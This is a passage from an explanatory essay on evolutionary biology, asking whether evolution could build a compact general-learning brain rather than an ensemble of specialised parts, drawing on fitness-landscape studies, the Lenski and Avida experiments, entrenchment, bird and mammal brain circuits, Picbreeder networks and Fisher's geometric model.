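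DNA sites that regulate genes can be much harder for evolution to optimise. *The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators* (Westmann, Goldbach and Wagner, 2026) measured how strongly three bacterial proteins reduced a gene's activity when they bound to tens of thousands of variants of their binding sites. Each protein's landscape had more than 2,000 peaks, or local optima, and only about 10 per cent of simulated populations reached a peak where the protein strongly reduced the gene's activity. Westmann and colleagues note that the corresponding landscapes in eukaryotes, which include animals, are much smoother.

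| Landscape | Genotypes | Peaks | Populations reaching a high peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| DHFR, working variants and their neighbours | 135,178 | 514 | 76.5% |
| DHFR, all measured variants | 261,382 | 4,055 | 69.1% |
| Fluorescent protein of a sea anemone | 8,192 | 75 | 32.4% |
| Three sets of bacterial binding sites | 31,975 to 43,222 each | over 2,000 each | about 10% |

The last row is not strictly comparable with the others. Westmann and colleagues called a site strong if it beat a natural site that was itself strong, and for two of the three proteins the natural site scored at least 0.95 on a scale where the best variant scored 1. They also discarded between a third and a half of the possible genotypes for lack of reliable data. A genotype can look like a peak because its fitter neighbour is missing, and measurement error can also create false peaks. Even so, the results in the table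 vary too widely to support a general rule about whether evolution gets stuck.

### Routes round a valley

A population may be able to get round a valley between two genotypes by changing a third gene. Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026) review the mathematics in *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*. A landscape without neutral mutations can have more than one peak only if some pair of mutations is harmful separately and beneficial together, or the reverse. But with enough genes, a landscape can have only one peak even if almost every pair of genes interacts in this way on almost any genetic background. So the toy example's valley between ab and AB does not by itself show that a population at ab is stuck.

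A population can also change genotype without gaining fitness. A neutral network is a set of genotypes with the same fitness, connected by single mutations. As a population drifts through the network, different genotypes come within one mutation of it, and one of them may be an improvement that was out of reach at the start.

The biologist Sergey Gavrilets argued that such networks should run through most of a large genotype space. Gavrilets and Gravner (1997), in *Percolation on the Fitness Hypercube and the Evolution of Reproductive Isolation*, analysed a simple case with L genes, two versions of each gene, and an independent chance p that each genotype is viable. A viable genotype then has about pL viable neighbours. If pL is below 1, most chains of viable genotypes soon end. If it is above 1, chains tend to branch faster than they end, and a large share of the viable genotypes join into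 one network. With 10,000 genes, this happens when slightly more than one genotype in 10,000 is viable. Gavrilets called these landscapes "holey" because they resemble a plain with holes more than a range of separate mountains.

Real fitness isn't random in this way, but RNA molecules have extensive neutral networks, because many sequences fold into the same shape. *The promiscuity and degeneracy of ten unique RNA base-pairing rules* reports simulations of RNA evolution under ten sets of rules for which letters can pair. On average, more than 80 per cent of populations reached the highest fitness under the rules RNA follows in nature, but far fewer did under some of the invented rules.

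These routes have limits. On the DHFR landscape, detours mattered little, since the shortest uphill route to a high peak averaged 6.65 mutations, compared with 6.06 on a perfectly smooth landscape. A connected network also doesn't guarantee that a better design lies next to any part of it. As Li and Zhang point out, the main difficulty in very large spaces may be finding a fitter genotype among a huge number of equally fit ones.

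### When the climb itself takes too long

A population may never reach a fitness peak even if an uphill route leads there. *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (Kaznatcheev, 2019) applies the theory of hard computational problems to fitness landscapes, including ones on which no two mutations are harmful separately and beneficial together. Such a landscape has a single peak, and a short uphill route leads to it from everywhere. But selection favours mutations that are beneficial now, whether or not they begin the shortest route. On some of these landscapes, populations that fix one beneficial mutation after another follow a path whose length grows exponentially with the number of genes. If the length doubled with every two genes added, 100 genes would mean about a million billion steps.

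Kaznatcheev also showed that on the hardest landscapes with valleys, no evolutionary process can find even a local peak quickly, even if it can move downhill. This result assumes that certain search problems have no fast solution, which most computer scientists accept but nobody has proved.

These worst-case results prove that hard landscapes exist, but Kaznatcheev leaves how common they are as an open empirical question. *Long-Term Dynamics of Adaptation in Asexual Populations* (Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski, 2013) reports that the fitness of *E. coli* in a laboratory experiment was still rising after 50,000 generations, along a curve with no upper limit. Kaznatcheev's hard landscapes would produce this kind of slow, continuing improvement, but so would ordinary diminishing returns from successive mutations.

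Hard fitness landscapes give a different reason why evolution might miss a compact design. An ensemble brain could be partway up an extremely long climb rather than at a local optimum.

### The bacteria that learned to eat citrate

Richard Lenski started that experiment in 1988 with twelve populations of *E. coli* from a single ancestor. Every day the bacteria get fresh liquid containing a little glucose and a lot of citrate. *E. coli* normally cannot take up citrate when oxygen is present, so it cannot use the larger food supply. One population began to use citrate after about 31,500 generations. The other eleven had not done so after 60,000.

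*Historical Contingency and the Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population of Escherichia coli* (Blount, Borland and Lenski, 2008) considers two explanations for the ability to use citrate. It might need one extremely rare mutation, which could have occurred at any time, or an ordinary mutation that works only in bacteria with certain earlier ones. The laboratory had frozen a sample of the population every 500 generations, so the researchers could revive bacteria from different dates and let them evolve again. If the first explanation were right, bacteria from early and late samples would be equally likely to produce citrate users.

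The researchers tested 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor and 9 trillion cells descended from bacteria of the first 15,000 generations, and found no citrate users. Bacteria from generation 20,000 onwards did produce citrate users, though rarely, so at least one enabling mutation must have arisen by then.

An enabling mutation can be beneficial when it first appears, with no valley to cross. Quandt, Gollihar and colleagues identified one such mutation in *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation in the Lenski evolution experiment* (2015). It helped the bacteria grow on acetate, a waste product of their own metabolism, and later helped the first, inefficient citrate users survive. This is the same path dependence as in the toy example.

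The long delay in Lenski's experiment also depended on the conditions. *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection Requires citT and dctA* (Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich, 2016) reports dozens of citrate-using mutants from *E. coli* kept for longer periods with citrate as the main remaining food. Some appeared within 12 generations and others within about 100. In Lenski's experiment, a slightly better citrate user had only a few hours to benefit before the next transfer to fresh glucose. So the same innovation can take tens of thousands of generations to evolve under some conditions and about 100 or fewer under others.

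### Harmful steps in digital organisms

In living populations, researchers can rarely identify every mutation on the way to a new ability. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) instead used Avida, a computer system in which short programs copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for processing time. A program earned extra time if it performed any of nine logic functions on pairs of numbers. The most complex function, EQU, checks whether the two numbers match at each binary digit. The programs have only one built-in logic operation, and they must use it at least five times to perform EQU.

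EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 populations that were also rewarded for simpler functions, but in none of another 50 that were rewarded only for EQU. No particular simpler function was essential, but populations needed some useful intermediate stages.

The researchers traced one successful line of descent through the 111 mutational steps from the ancestor to the first program that performed EQU. Of these, 45 were beneficial, 48 neutral and 18 harmful. The last step before EQU appeared destroyed a simpler function and roughly halved the program's fitness. When the researchers undid that mutation in the finished program, it could no longer perform EQU, so EQU depended on the mutation.

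This doesn't establish that harmful mutations help evolution overall, because a population without them might have found another route. *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones in adaptive evolution* (Covert, Lenski and colleagues, 2013) tested this by blocking every harmful mutation in some Avida populations as soon as it arose. In the long run, these populations reached significantly lower fitness than populations that were allowed harmful mutations. The advantage of allowing them shrank or vanished at much higher or lower mutation rates, but it persisted with sexual recombination.

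Proteins may cross valleys too, at least where mutations are frequent. In *How Often Do Protein Genes Navigate Valleys of Low Fitness?*, Nelson and Grishin (2019) simulated tiny proteins evolving under conditions like those in human mitochondria, the cell's energy-producing structures, which have their own DNA. Over about six million years, roughly 3 per cent of gene copies had an ancestor that crossed a valley about half a per cent deep. They estimate about 10 per cent for somewhat longer proteins. But they assumed a mutation rate about 2,000 times the one that Durrett and Schmidt used for ordinary human DNA. And in the deepest crossings, the second mutation largely restored the chemistry that the first had disrupted, so these crossings were closer to repairs than to new designs.

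### From enzymes to brains

The human genome has about 3 billion letters, so each genome has about 9 billion neighbours that differ by one letter. With the population size and mutation rate that Durrett and Schmidt assumed, about 600,000 new mutations arise per generation, so any particular one arises about once every 15,000 generations. The whole genome would be at a local optimum only if none of those 9 billion changes were beneficial, which is hard to believe. But most improvements would have nothing to do with the brain's architecture, and a population could keep acquiring them without getting any closer to a compact brain.

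The landscape studies may also make escape look easier than it would be for a brain, because their simulated populations start from random genotypes. On the DHFR landscape, most of those genotypes encoded broken versions of the enzyme, with plenty of room for improvement. An ancestral brain was the product of hundreds of millions of years of selection. If its design was already on a local peak, we can learn little about its chances of escape from the share of random starting points that lead to a higher peak.

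Going from an ensemble to a compact brain would also be a different kind of change, because it would alter the way many parts develop and work together. Reaching a high peak on the DHFR landscape means replacing up to three amino acids in an enzyme that keeps doing the same job. All 74 high peaks have one of two chemically similar amino acids at the key position, so they are variants of one solution. The citrate and EQU experiments come closer because they produced new abilities, but the bacteria used a transport protein they already had, and Avida's designers decided in advance which intermediate functions to reward.

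There is little direct evidence about the genes that control development. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes experiments on DNA that switches genes on in fruit fly embryos. Single mutations in this DNA often affected several features at once, and small numbers of mutations rarely produced a new pattern. The review tentatively concludes that developmental landscapes could be highly constrained, which would make a new brain architecture harder to reach than a better enzyme. But it also notes that peaks and valleys shift with the environment, and animals have lived through many environmental changes.

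Of these experiments, the comparison in Avida seems the most relevant to brains. EQU evolved in almost half of the populations when simpler functions were rewarded, and in none when they weren't. For a compact brain, the equivalent question is whether a slightly more general learning process would have benefited an animal that still relied mostly on specialized mechanisms. If so, evolution could have built a general process gradually alongside those mechanisms before it replaced any of them.

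## Once a brain design exists, can evolution replace it?

A general learning process that developed alongside an animal's older, specialised mechanisms could replace them only if the rest of the animal could do without them. Replacing them becomes harder the longer they have been there, because evolution keeps adding structures that rely on them.

### Entrenchment

An embryo develops in stages, each building on earlier ones. The philosopher of biology William Wimsatt uses the term "generative entrenchment" for the degree to which later structures and activities depend on a feature. A mutation that alters a deeply entrenched feature also disturbs much of what depends on it, and most of those disturbances are harmful. An early feature can therefore persist even if it was never the best available.

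Suppose, as an invented example, that when a feature changes, each structure that depends on it has a 95 per cent chance of still working, independently of the others. With ten such structures, the chance that they all still work is about 60 per cent. With a hundred, it is about 0.6 per cent. The feature mutates as often as before, but almost every change to it now needs several compensating changes elsewhere, so evolution would have to cross a fitness valley to reach a better alternative.

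The usual anatomical example is the recurrent laryngeal nerve, which controls most of the muscles of the voice box. On the left side, it runs from the brain down into the chest, loops under the aorta and climbs back up the neck. In a giraffe, this route is several metres long. The corresponding nerve in fish runs fairly directly to the gills, passing behind an artery. As necks lengthened and the heart moved back in the descendants of fish, the artery pulled the nerve along. Each extra centimetre did little harm, whereas a direct route would have required a different arrangement of nerve and artery in the embryo.

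A direct route is possible. In fewer than one person in a hundred, an artery on the right side forms abnormally and the right-hand nerve goes straight to the voice box. But this improvement comes with a misplaced artery, which can press on the gullet.

The vertebrate retina is a more doubtful example, because its layout may have benefits. Light passes through layers of nerve cells before it reaches the light-sensitive cells, and the nerve fibres leave the eye through a gap that causes a blind spot. Octopus eyes, which evolved separately, have their light-sensitive cells in front and no blind spot. But the vertebrate layout puts the light-sensitive cells against a layer of tissue that renews their pigment and removes their waste, with a rich blood supply just behind. Other cells guide light through the retina, which reduces the disadvantage of having nerve cells in the way.

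These benefits do not explain how the layout began, because they may have evolved later, around an arrangement that evolution could not reverse. But they make it hard to tell whether the layout persists because evolution cannot replace it or because it works well, and the same problem arises with brains.

### A ratchet in a hormone receptor

Biologists can rarely tell from anatomy which mutations hold an old design in place. Joe Thornton's group identified such mutations in the glucocorticoid receptor, a protein that switches genes on or off when the stress hormone cortisol binds to it. The group inferred the sequences of the receptor's extinct ancestors from living descendants, then made those ancestors in the laboratory.

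Carroll, Ortlund and Thornton (2011), in *Mechanisms for the Evolution of a Derived Function*, trace the glucocorticoid receptor to a gene duplication about 450 million years ago. The other copy became the mineralocorticoid receptor, which largely kept the ancestor's functions. The glucocorticoid receptor is less sensitive to hormones in general and more selective for cortisol and related hormones.

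*Bridging non-overlapping reads illuminates high-order epistasis between distal protein sites* reports that the new preference for cortisol depended on a rare combination of seven mutations. Five changed which hormones the receptor responded to, but these five alone would have stopped it from working. The other two stabilised the protein enough to tolerate them. Because the stabilising mutations had little effect on the ancestral receptor, there is no obvious reason selection would have favoured them in advance, and they probably became common by chance.

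In 2009, Jamie Bridgham, Eric Ortlund and Thornton tested whether evolution could have gone back. They took the newer receptor and restored the ancestral amino acids at the positions that had changed its function. The resulting receptor did not work at all, because five later mutations that improved the receptor in its new role had also removed supports that the old shape needed. When the researchers also reversed those five, the ancestral function returned.

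Reversing the five later mutations on their own did not improve the old function, so selection for that function would not have favoured these first steps towards restoring it. The group called this an epistatic ratchet, which *A novel nuclear receptor subfamily enlightens the origin of heterodimerization* defines as a series of key mutations that make changes irreversible. A similar ratchet in the genes that build brains could stop a lineage from returning to an earlier design from which a compact one could have evolved.

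But the experiment blocked only one way back, and different mutations might have restored the old function. Interactions between mutations can also open routes. Anderson, McKeown and Thornton (2015), in *Intermolecular epistasis shaped the function and evolution of an ancient transcription factor*, studied an ancient receptor that changed which DNA sequences it recognised about 500 million years ago. They measured every combination of the relevant changes in the protein and the DNA, and found that interactions within and between the two molecules were essential to the new pairing. Metzger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Epistasis facilitates functional evolution in an ancient transcription factor*, argue that such interactions make new functions easier to evolve because they put proteins that recognise different DNA sequences one mutation apart.

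Duplication offers another way round entrenchment. One copy of the receptor gene could change because the other still did most of the ancestral job. Similarly, brains can evolve a new structure that gradually takes over work from an older one, without losing the older one. Fish and frogs depend heavily on a part of the midbrain called the optic tectum for vision. Mammals still have it, and it helps direct their gaze, but they rely mostly on the cortex to recognise objects.

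### What vertebrate brains have kept

All vertebrates share a basic brain organisation, though the sizes and proportions of its parts vary widely, as D'Aniello, Di Cosmo and colleagues (2019) note in *Mosaic and Concerted Brain Evolution*. Trout and humans, for example, both have a hindbrain, a midbrain and a forebrain. According to *Molecular biology of serotonergic systems in avian brains*, the midbrain and hindbrain have stayed relatively similar across vertebrates while the forebrain has changed greatly. Entrenchment would help explain this, since the hindbrain controls breathing and heartbeat and an animal with a faulty one soon dies. But the hindbrain would also change little if it already did its job well.

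The most striking differences are in the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain. In mammals, the pallium includes the neocortex, a sheet of tissue that mostly has six layers. In birds, most of the pallium consists of clusters of neurons with no obvious layers.

Biologists also disagree about whether evolution can enlarge one region of the brain without enlarging the rest. Barbara Finlay and Richard Darlington (1995) analysed 131 species of primates, bats and insectivores and found that the size of the whole brain largely predicts the sizes of its parts. They also found that the parts whose neurons form late in development become disproportionately large in big brains. Willemet (2020) calls this the "late equals large" model in the commentary *Mosaic and Concerted Brain Evolution*.

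Neurons come from a pool of dividing cells. Suppose the pool doubles with each round of division, and evolution stretches the whole schedule of brain development by 20 per cent. A structure that used to form after 10 rounds now forms after 12, from a pool 4 times as large. A structure that used to form after 20 rounds now forms after 24, from a pool 16 times as large. A single change in timing can therefore enlarge the whole brain, and late structures such as the neocortex most of all. On this view, selection for almost any ability would tend to produce a bigger brain overall.

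The alternative is mosaic evolution, in which regions change size separately. According to *Brain structure evolution in a basal vertebrate clade*, selection should enlarge only the regions that an animal needs, because brain tissue uses a lot of energy. Robert Barton and Paul Harvey (2000) found that the neocortex is about five times as large in primates as in insectivores, after allowing for the size of the rest of the brain. They also found that regions with strong connections to each other had changed size together, independently of other regions. As *Understanding the Evolution of Mammalian Brain Structures* points out, the two sides drew opposite conclusions from the same data on mammals.

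Both seem to be partly right. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* compares neuron numbers in 41 species from six mammal groups. Brain regions mostly scaled together, but some groups, including primates, departed from the common pattern in their own ways. In the simulations of *An agent-based model clarifies the importance of functional and developmental integration*, coordinated growth of brain regions did well when animals had to adapt quickly to extreme and variable conditions. Separate growth did better when conditions were stable and getting each region's size right mattered more than speed. This suggests that the coupling between regions may itself evolve, rather than simply limiting what evolution can do.

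Both accounts leave room for a general process to evolve. If regions grow together, selection for better eyesight, for example, would also give an animal extra neocortex that no narrow task required, and this extra tissue might later serve a more general purpose. If regions grow separately, the neocortex can expand while an entrenched hindbrain stays the same. But these studies concern the size of regions, and a region can grow fivefold without any change in how its circuits work.

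### Did birds and mammals build the same circuit twice?

Biologists can investigate whether evolution can rebuild the circuits themselves by comparing lineages that separated long ago. Birds and mammals last shared an ancestor about 320 million years ago, and both lineages have since produced clever animals. *The Functioning of a Cortex without Layers* reports that some birds make tools, handle abstract numbers, reason about causes and anticipate the future. Birds have no layered neocortex, so these abilities don't require one.

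Layers and clusters of neurons can have similar wiring, though. In both birds and mammals, sensory signals pass through a relay called the thalamus to one population of neurons in the pallium. Those neurons pass the signals to a second population, which combines them, and a third sends the result out of the pallium. *Functional constraints in the evolution of brain circuits* recounts how Harvey Karten noticed the resemblance in the 1960s and proposed that birds and mammals had inherited the same circuit from their common ancestor.

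If Karten is right, this circuit evolved only once, so the intelligence of birds and mammals is weaker evidence for its merits than it seems. The circuit may have lasted because it is excellent or because too much came to depend on it. If the two lineages evolved it separately, pure historical accident is a less likely explanation, and the circuit is more likely to be either a good solution or an easy one to reach from an early vertebrate forebrain. Both lineages could still have evolved the nearest workable design rather than a better, compact one further away.

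A third possibility is that similar abilities come from circuits that work in quite different ways. Then no single plan is necessary for intelligence, and we can learn less from the human brain's layout about what intelligence requires. If one of the brains with these abilities were clearly compact, it would count against the claim that only an ensemble can work. Two different ensembles with the same abilities would show only that ensembles can be built in more than one way.

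Three papers in *Science* in 2025 provided new evidence. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues traced how the circuit develops in chicks, mice and geckos. To mark neurons born at different times, they injected chick embryos at different ages with a chemical that dividing cells build into their DNA. They could then see where the marked neurons ended up and which part of the circuit they belonged to.

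Neurons form in a different order in chicks and mice. In the chick's main sensory region, the dorsal ventricular ridge, the neurons that receive signals from the thalamus form first, while in the mouse's neocortex other neurons form before them. The last neurons to form in the mouse's neocortex combine signals, whereas the last to form in the corresponding part of the chick's brain do not join the sensory circuit.

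The two circuits also come from different parts of the embryo. The mouse's neocortex develops from the dorsal pallium, and the chick's ridge develops from the ventral pallium, which in mammals mostly produces the amygdala and areas that process smell. Geckos have one circuit that develops in roughly the mammalian order and another that follows the order of the chick's ridge. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues concluded that birds and mammals probably evolved their circuits separately.

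This conclusion assumes that an inherited circuit must still develop in the same region and order as it did in the ancestor. The researchers defend this assumption by noting that the same dating method had shown that circuits in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, develop in a tightly conserved order across birds, reptiles and mammals. The method can therefore detect shared ancestry where development has stayed the same, but development may have changed in other circuits. Some biologists also dispute how distinct the dorsal and ventral regions are.

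The other two papers compared cells by their gene activity and by the DNA that controls it. *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* reports that a dorsal and a ventral region of the chicken's pallium become more alike in gene activity late in development. This weakens the argument from embryonic location, since location does not always determine what a cell becomes. It weakens the opposite argument equally, because cells can become alike without sharing an origin.

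*Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* used deep learning to compare the stretches of DNA that switch genes on in each type of cell. Inhibitory neurons, which quieten other neurons, were very similar in birds and mammals. Excitatory neurons, which carry most of the signals through the circuit, varied more. The closest match was between neurons in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex and neurons in the mesopallium, part of the bird pallium. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues found much the same pattern, including the resemblance between the mesopallium and some deep-layer neurons. These results suggest that birds and mammals inherited their inhibitory neurons from a common ancestor with little change, while their excitatory neurons diverged considerably.

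Whichever side is right, evolution has made a substantial change to an existing brain. If the circuit was inherited, then in at least one lineage it now develops in a different region and in a different order, even though entrenchment should make early developmental steps the hardest to change. If it was not inherited, evolution added a new sensory circuit to a forebrain that already worked.

But birds and mammals both started with a pallium, a thalamus and a stock of inhibitory neurons. Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025) quotes Marco Grillo, one of the researchers, comparing the circuits with the wings of birds and bats. Those wings evolved separately, but both are modified forelimbs inherited from a four-limbed common ancestor. Because the two lineages began with the same parts, both could easily have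 missed the same compact design.

### Octopuses

Octopuses provide a more independent comparison because their last common ancestor with vertebrates lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had a much simpler nervous system. A common octopus has about 500 million neurons, most of them in its arms, which can perform many movements with little direction from the brain. Octopuses can learn to tell shapes apart, open jars and find their way back to a den, so flexible learning does not require a nervous system organized like a vertebrate's.

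The octopus's vertical lobe, which is important for learning and memory, spreads incoming signals across about 25 million tiny neurons and then gathers them onto a much smaller number of large ones. The brain structures insects use to learn about smells have a similar arrangement. Very different nervous systems may therefore have converged on similar circuits for learning.

The octopus is less useful as evidence about general intelligence, because nobody has shown that it matches crows or apes across a similar range of problems. Its nervous system also isn't obviously compact. Its brain and arms divide the work in a way that looks more like an ensemble, though some of the learning within it could still rely on one widely applicable process.

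### Two networks that draw the same picture

Animals that differ in their brains also differ in their bodies, habits and abilities, so it is hard to isolate the effect of evolutionary history on brain design. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) removes most of these differences by comparing small artificial neural networks that produce the same output but were developed in different ways.

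Each network draws a single picture. It takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre as inputs, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running it on every pixel produces the full image. Each neuron also has a value at every pixel, so the researchers could display its activity as an image and see how the network builds the picture.

One set of networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents, and the software mutated the networks that produced them to make the next 15. The networks started small and occasionally gained new neurons and connections. Nobody set an overall target, and visitors could continue from pictures that others had published. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

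Kumar and colleagues then rearranged the skull network into regular layers without changing what it computed. They gave a second network the same layers but random connection strengths, and trained it to copy the skull. They used stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts all the connections slightly to reduce the error. After 100,000 steps, the copy looked effectively identical to the original.

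The networks were very different inside. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appeared early and persisted through the layers, with different neurons handling features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network contained a patchwork of irregular patterns and did not produce a symmetrical image until the final layer. When the researchers varied a single connection in the Picbreeder network, the skull might open its mouth or wink. In the trained network, the same kind of change distorted the skull and usually broke its symmetry.

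The researchers call the trained network's organisation "fractured" because it handles one regularity with several separate mechanisms, and "entangled" because features that should be independent affect each other. The ideal alternative, a "unified factored representation", handles each regularity once and keeps independent features apart. Such a representation is not the same as a compact architecture, because a network with separate mechanisms for the eyes and the mouth is factored but might still count as a well-organised ensemble.

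Kumar and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the order in which features appeared. Symmetry arose between steps 20 and 36 of the skull's ancestry, long before anything looked like a skull, and later features built on it. Entrenchment helped here because the feature that became hard to remove was useful. The trained network was fitted directly to the finished image and learned the two halves separately. Kumar and colleagues expect that unifying them afterwards would be difficult and would probably take a lot of computation.

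They also tested two simpler explanations. The first was that the trained network's order was present but spread across neurons, making it hard to see. They recombined the neurons' activity mathematically and varied groups of connections in random directions, but the network still looked disorganised. The second was that the result depended on Picbreeder's unusual mix of neuron types. Replacing that mix with a standard one made no difference.

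The evidence is still limited to three pictures (a skull, a butterfly and an apple), chosen from thousands that Picbreeder's users found. The researchers judged the networks' organisation mainly by looking at them, and chose examples that showed both methods at their best, though they published the full set. The two methods also differ in several ways at once, including the use of human judgement, the gradual growth of the network and the lack of a fixed target.

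An earlier experiment by Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley helps separate these causes. They used Picbreeder's type of evolutionary algorithm but gave it particular Picbreeder images as targets, instead of having people choose which images to breed. The resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the originals. This suggests that the algorithm alone is not enough to produce the tidier design, but it doesn't show whether the fixed target or the lack of human judgement made the difference.

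The result is hard to apply to brains mainly because it depends on human judgement. People like symmetry, and they may choose a picture because it looks like it could lead to something interesting. Natural selection doesn't favour a trait for what it might lead to, though over long periods lineages that adapt easily may outlast others.

A network's internal organisation also affects what it can learn next. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) repeatedly trained networks to change one part of a pattern and then restore it, checking whether the rest of the pattern was preserved. In one test, the pattern was the V-shaped graph of y = |x|, and the networks were trained to make only the right-hand side steeper or shallower. Networks with a unified design forgot much less than conventionally trained ones, as long as the new pattern fitted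 their existing organisation and did not differ too much from the old one.

Two brain designs that produced the same behaviour using the same resources would be equally fit, so selection would not immediately favour the more unified one. Which design a species ended up with could depend on which regularities its ancestors' brains happened to capture first.

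## Why might selection favour many specialised parts?

Besides historical accident, a brain might be an ensemble because ensembles are easier than compact designs for evolution to build, and easier to improve once they exist.

### Two watchmakers

The best-known argument about building comes from the social scientist Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches each have about 1,000 parts. Customers keep telephoning, and an unfinished assembly falls apart when the watchmaker puts it down to answer. Tempus assembles all 1,000 parts in one run. Hora makes stable sub-assemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. This takes him 100 + 10 + 1 = 111 small assemblies, and a phone call destroys only the one he is working on.

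Suppose the phone rings during one step in every hundred. Tempus finishes a watch only if he adds 1,000 parts without a call, and the chance of that is 0.99^1000, or about 43 in a million. Hora's chance of completing an assembly of ten is 0.99^10, or about 90 per cent. The exact average number of steps needed to get n in a row without a call is (0.99^(−n) − 1)/0.01. This gives about 2.3 million steps per watch for Tempus and about 1,170 for all of Hora's assemblies, so Tempus needs about 2,000 times as long. Simon estimated about 4,000 times as long because his shortcut counts only five steps for each of Hora's attempts, although about nine attempts in ten succeed and take ten steps.

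Hora's advantage depends heavily on how often the phone rings. With one call in every thousand steps, Tempus takes only about one and a half times as long as Hora.

In evolution, a stable sub-assembly corresponds to an intermediate form that persists once it exists. Simon concluded that the time needed to evolve something complex depends mainly on how many such forms lie along the way. Keeping each partial success saves time, as in Wilf and Ewens's word-guessing example.

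An ensemble brain seems well suited to this kind of assembly. An animal could acquire a detector for moving prey, then a sense of direction, then a memory for where it stored food. Each would be useful on its own while the next evolved. A compact process that did nothing until all its parts were in place would be like one of Tempus's watches, which fell apart if he put it down unfinished.

But Hora's and Tempus's watches both do only one job, so building something from sub-assemblies is different from giving it many narrow mechanisms. A general learning process could also evolve in useful stages, perhaps by first storing recent events, then predicting what usually follows, then applying those predictions to similar situations. Simon's definition of a hierarchy includes nylon, a chain of identical units that is stable at any length. A brain that repeated one general-purpose circuit many times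 would be similar, because once the circuit worked, evolution would only have to make more copies.

Simon's argument therefore counts against any design that lacks useful intermediate stages. It supports ensembles over compact designs only if the compact ones have fewer such stages, and his watchmaker example does not show whether they do.

### When one change affects everything

Simon also noticed that in many natural systems, the components of each part interact strongly with each other but only weakly with those of other parts. He compared this to a building with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions within them. Temperatures even out within hours inside each room but take days to even out across the building. If a brain has this structure, a mutation can change one part without disturbing the rest much.

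The geneticist and statistician Ronald Fisher published a model in 1930 that shows roughly how much this matters. He represented an organism as a point in a space with one dimension for each independent trait. The closer the point is to an optimum, the better adapted the organism. A mutation moves the point a distance r in a random direction. In the usual version of the model, every mutation changes every trait to some extent, which is an extreme form of pleiotropy, the effect of one gene on several traits.

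Let d be the distance to the optimum. Sideways movement takes the organism further from the optimum, so a mutation is beneficial only if it also moves the organism more than r²/2d in the optimum's direction. With n traits, there are many ways to go sideways, and a random mutation typically moves only about r/√n towards or away from the optimum. As *Fisher’s geometric model and the cost of complexity* (2021) shows, the chance that a mutation helps is therefore about

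1 − Φ(r√n/2d),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, that lies below x. The approximation is very good once there are ten or more traits. If mutations are a fifth as long as the distance to the optimum, so that r/d = 0.2, the results are:

| Traits affected (n) | Chance that a mutation helps | Speed of adaptation, compared with 25 traits |
|---|---|---|
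| 25 | 31% | 1 |
| 100 | 16% | about 1/11 |
| 400 | 2% | about 1/580 |

The last column uses a formula that Orr (2000) derived in *Adaptation and the Cost of Complexity* for the speed at which a population approaches the optimum. As the number of traits grows, this speed falls faster than the chance of a helpful mutation, because each helpful mutation also makes less progress on average and, with a smaller advantage, is more likely to disappear by chance while it is still rare. Smaller mutations are more often beneficial, but they have the same two drawbacks. Orr found that the rate of adaptation falls at least as fast as 1/n, and called this the cost of complexity.

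If one process does all of an animal's thinking, any mutation that alters that process may affect everything the animal does. A change that improves its judgement of distance might spoil its memory for faces. In an ensemble of specialised mechanisms, the same improvement could occur in a mechanism that deals only with distance. The ensemble should therefore adapt faster, especially when the animal already does most things well and a random change would probably do more harm than good.

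Real mutations seem to affect fewer traits than Fisher's model assumes. Wang, Liao and Zhang (2010), in *Genomic patterns of pleiotropy and the evolution of complexity*, analysed large numbers of yeast, nematode worm and mouse mutants. For most genes, deletion noticeably altered only a tiny fraction of the measured traits. Genes also tended to fall into groups, each mainly affecting its own group of traits. Genes that affected more traits had larger effects on each one, which partly offsets the cost of complexity. Wang and colleagues calculated that organisms of intermediate complexity, rather than the simplest ones, should adapt fastest.

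Yıldırım and James (2026) compared mice, fruit flies and yeast in *Gene-level complexity explains genome-wide variation in the distribution of fitness effects* and found similarly mixed results. The more complex species adapted more slowly, but within each genome, adaptation tended to be fastest in genes under intermediate constraint, where mutations were neither especially harmful nor especially harmless. The comparison between species is weak evidence for Orr's cost, because it covers only three species that differ in many other ways.

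Biologists still disagree about how widespread pleiotropy is. *Extent and context dependence of pleiotropy revealed by high-throughput single-cell phenotyping* notes that some individual genetic variants are associated with seemingly unrelated immune, neurological and digestive symptoms. Experiments on mutants can also miss small effects. Even if most mutations affect few bodily traits, a mutation that changes a general learning process could still affect an animal's performance on many tasks.

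But affecting many tasks is not necessarily a disadvantage. Suppose a mutation lets an animal retain memories for longer, so it becomes better at remembering routes, rivals and sources of food. Fisher's model counts independent traits, but these abilities improve together, so the mutation acts more like one that affects a single trait. Yıldırım and James point to experiments in which highly pleiotropic mutations helped populations adapt. Researchers have explained these results by mutations improving several traits together in this way.

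Interference is a serious problem for a compact brain only when different tasks place conflicting demands on the same process. An animal that falls ill after eating a berry should learn from that one experience, but an animal judging which of two streams usually has more fish should average over many visits. A single fixed learning rate would work badly for one of these tasks. Separate mechanisms would solve the problem, but so would one process that could adjust its learning rate.

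### What makes a simulated network modular?

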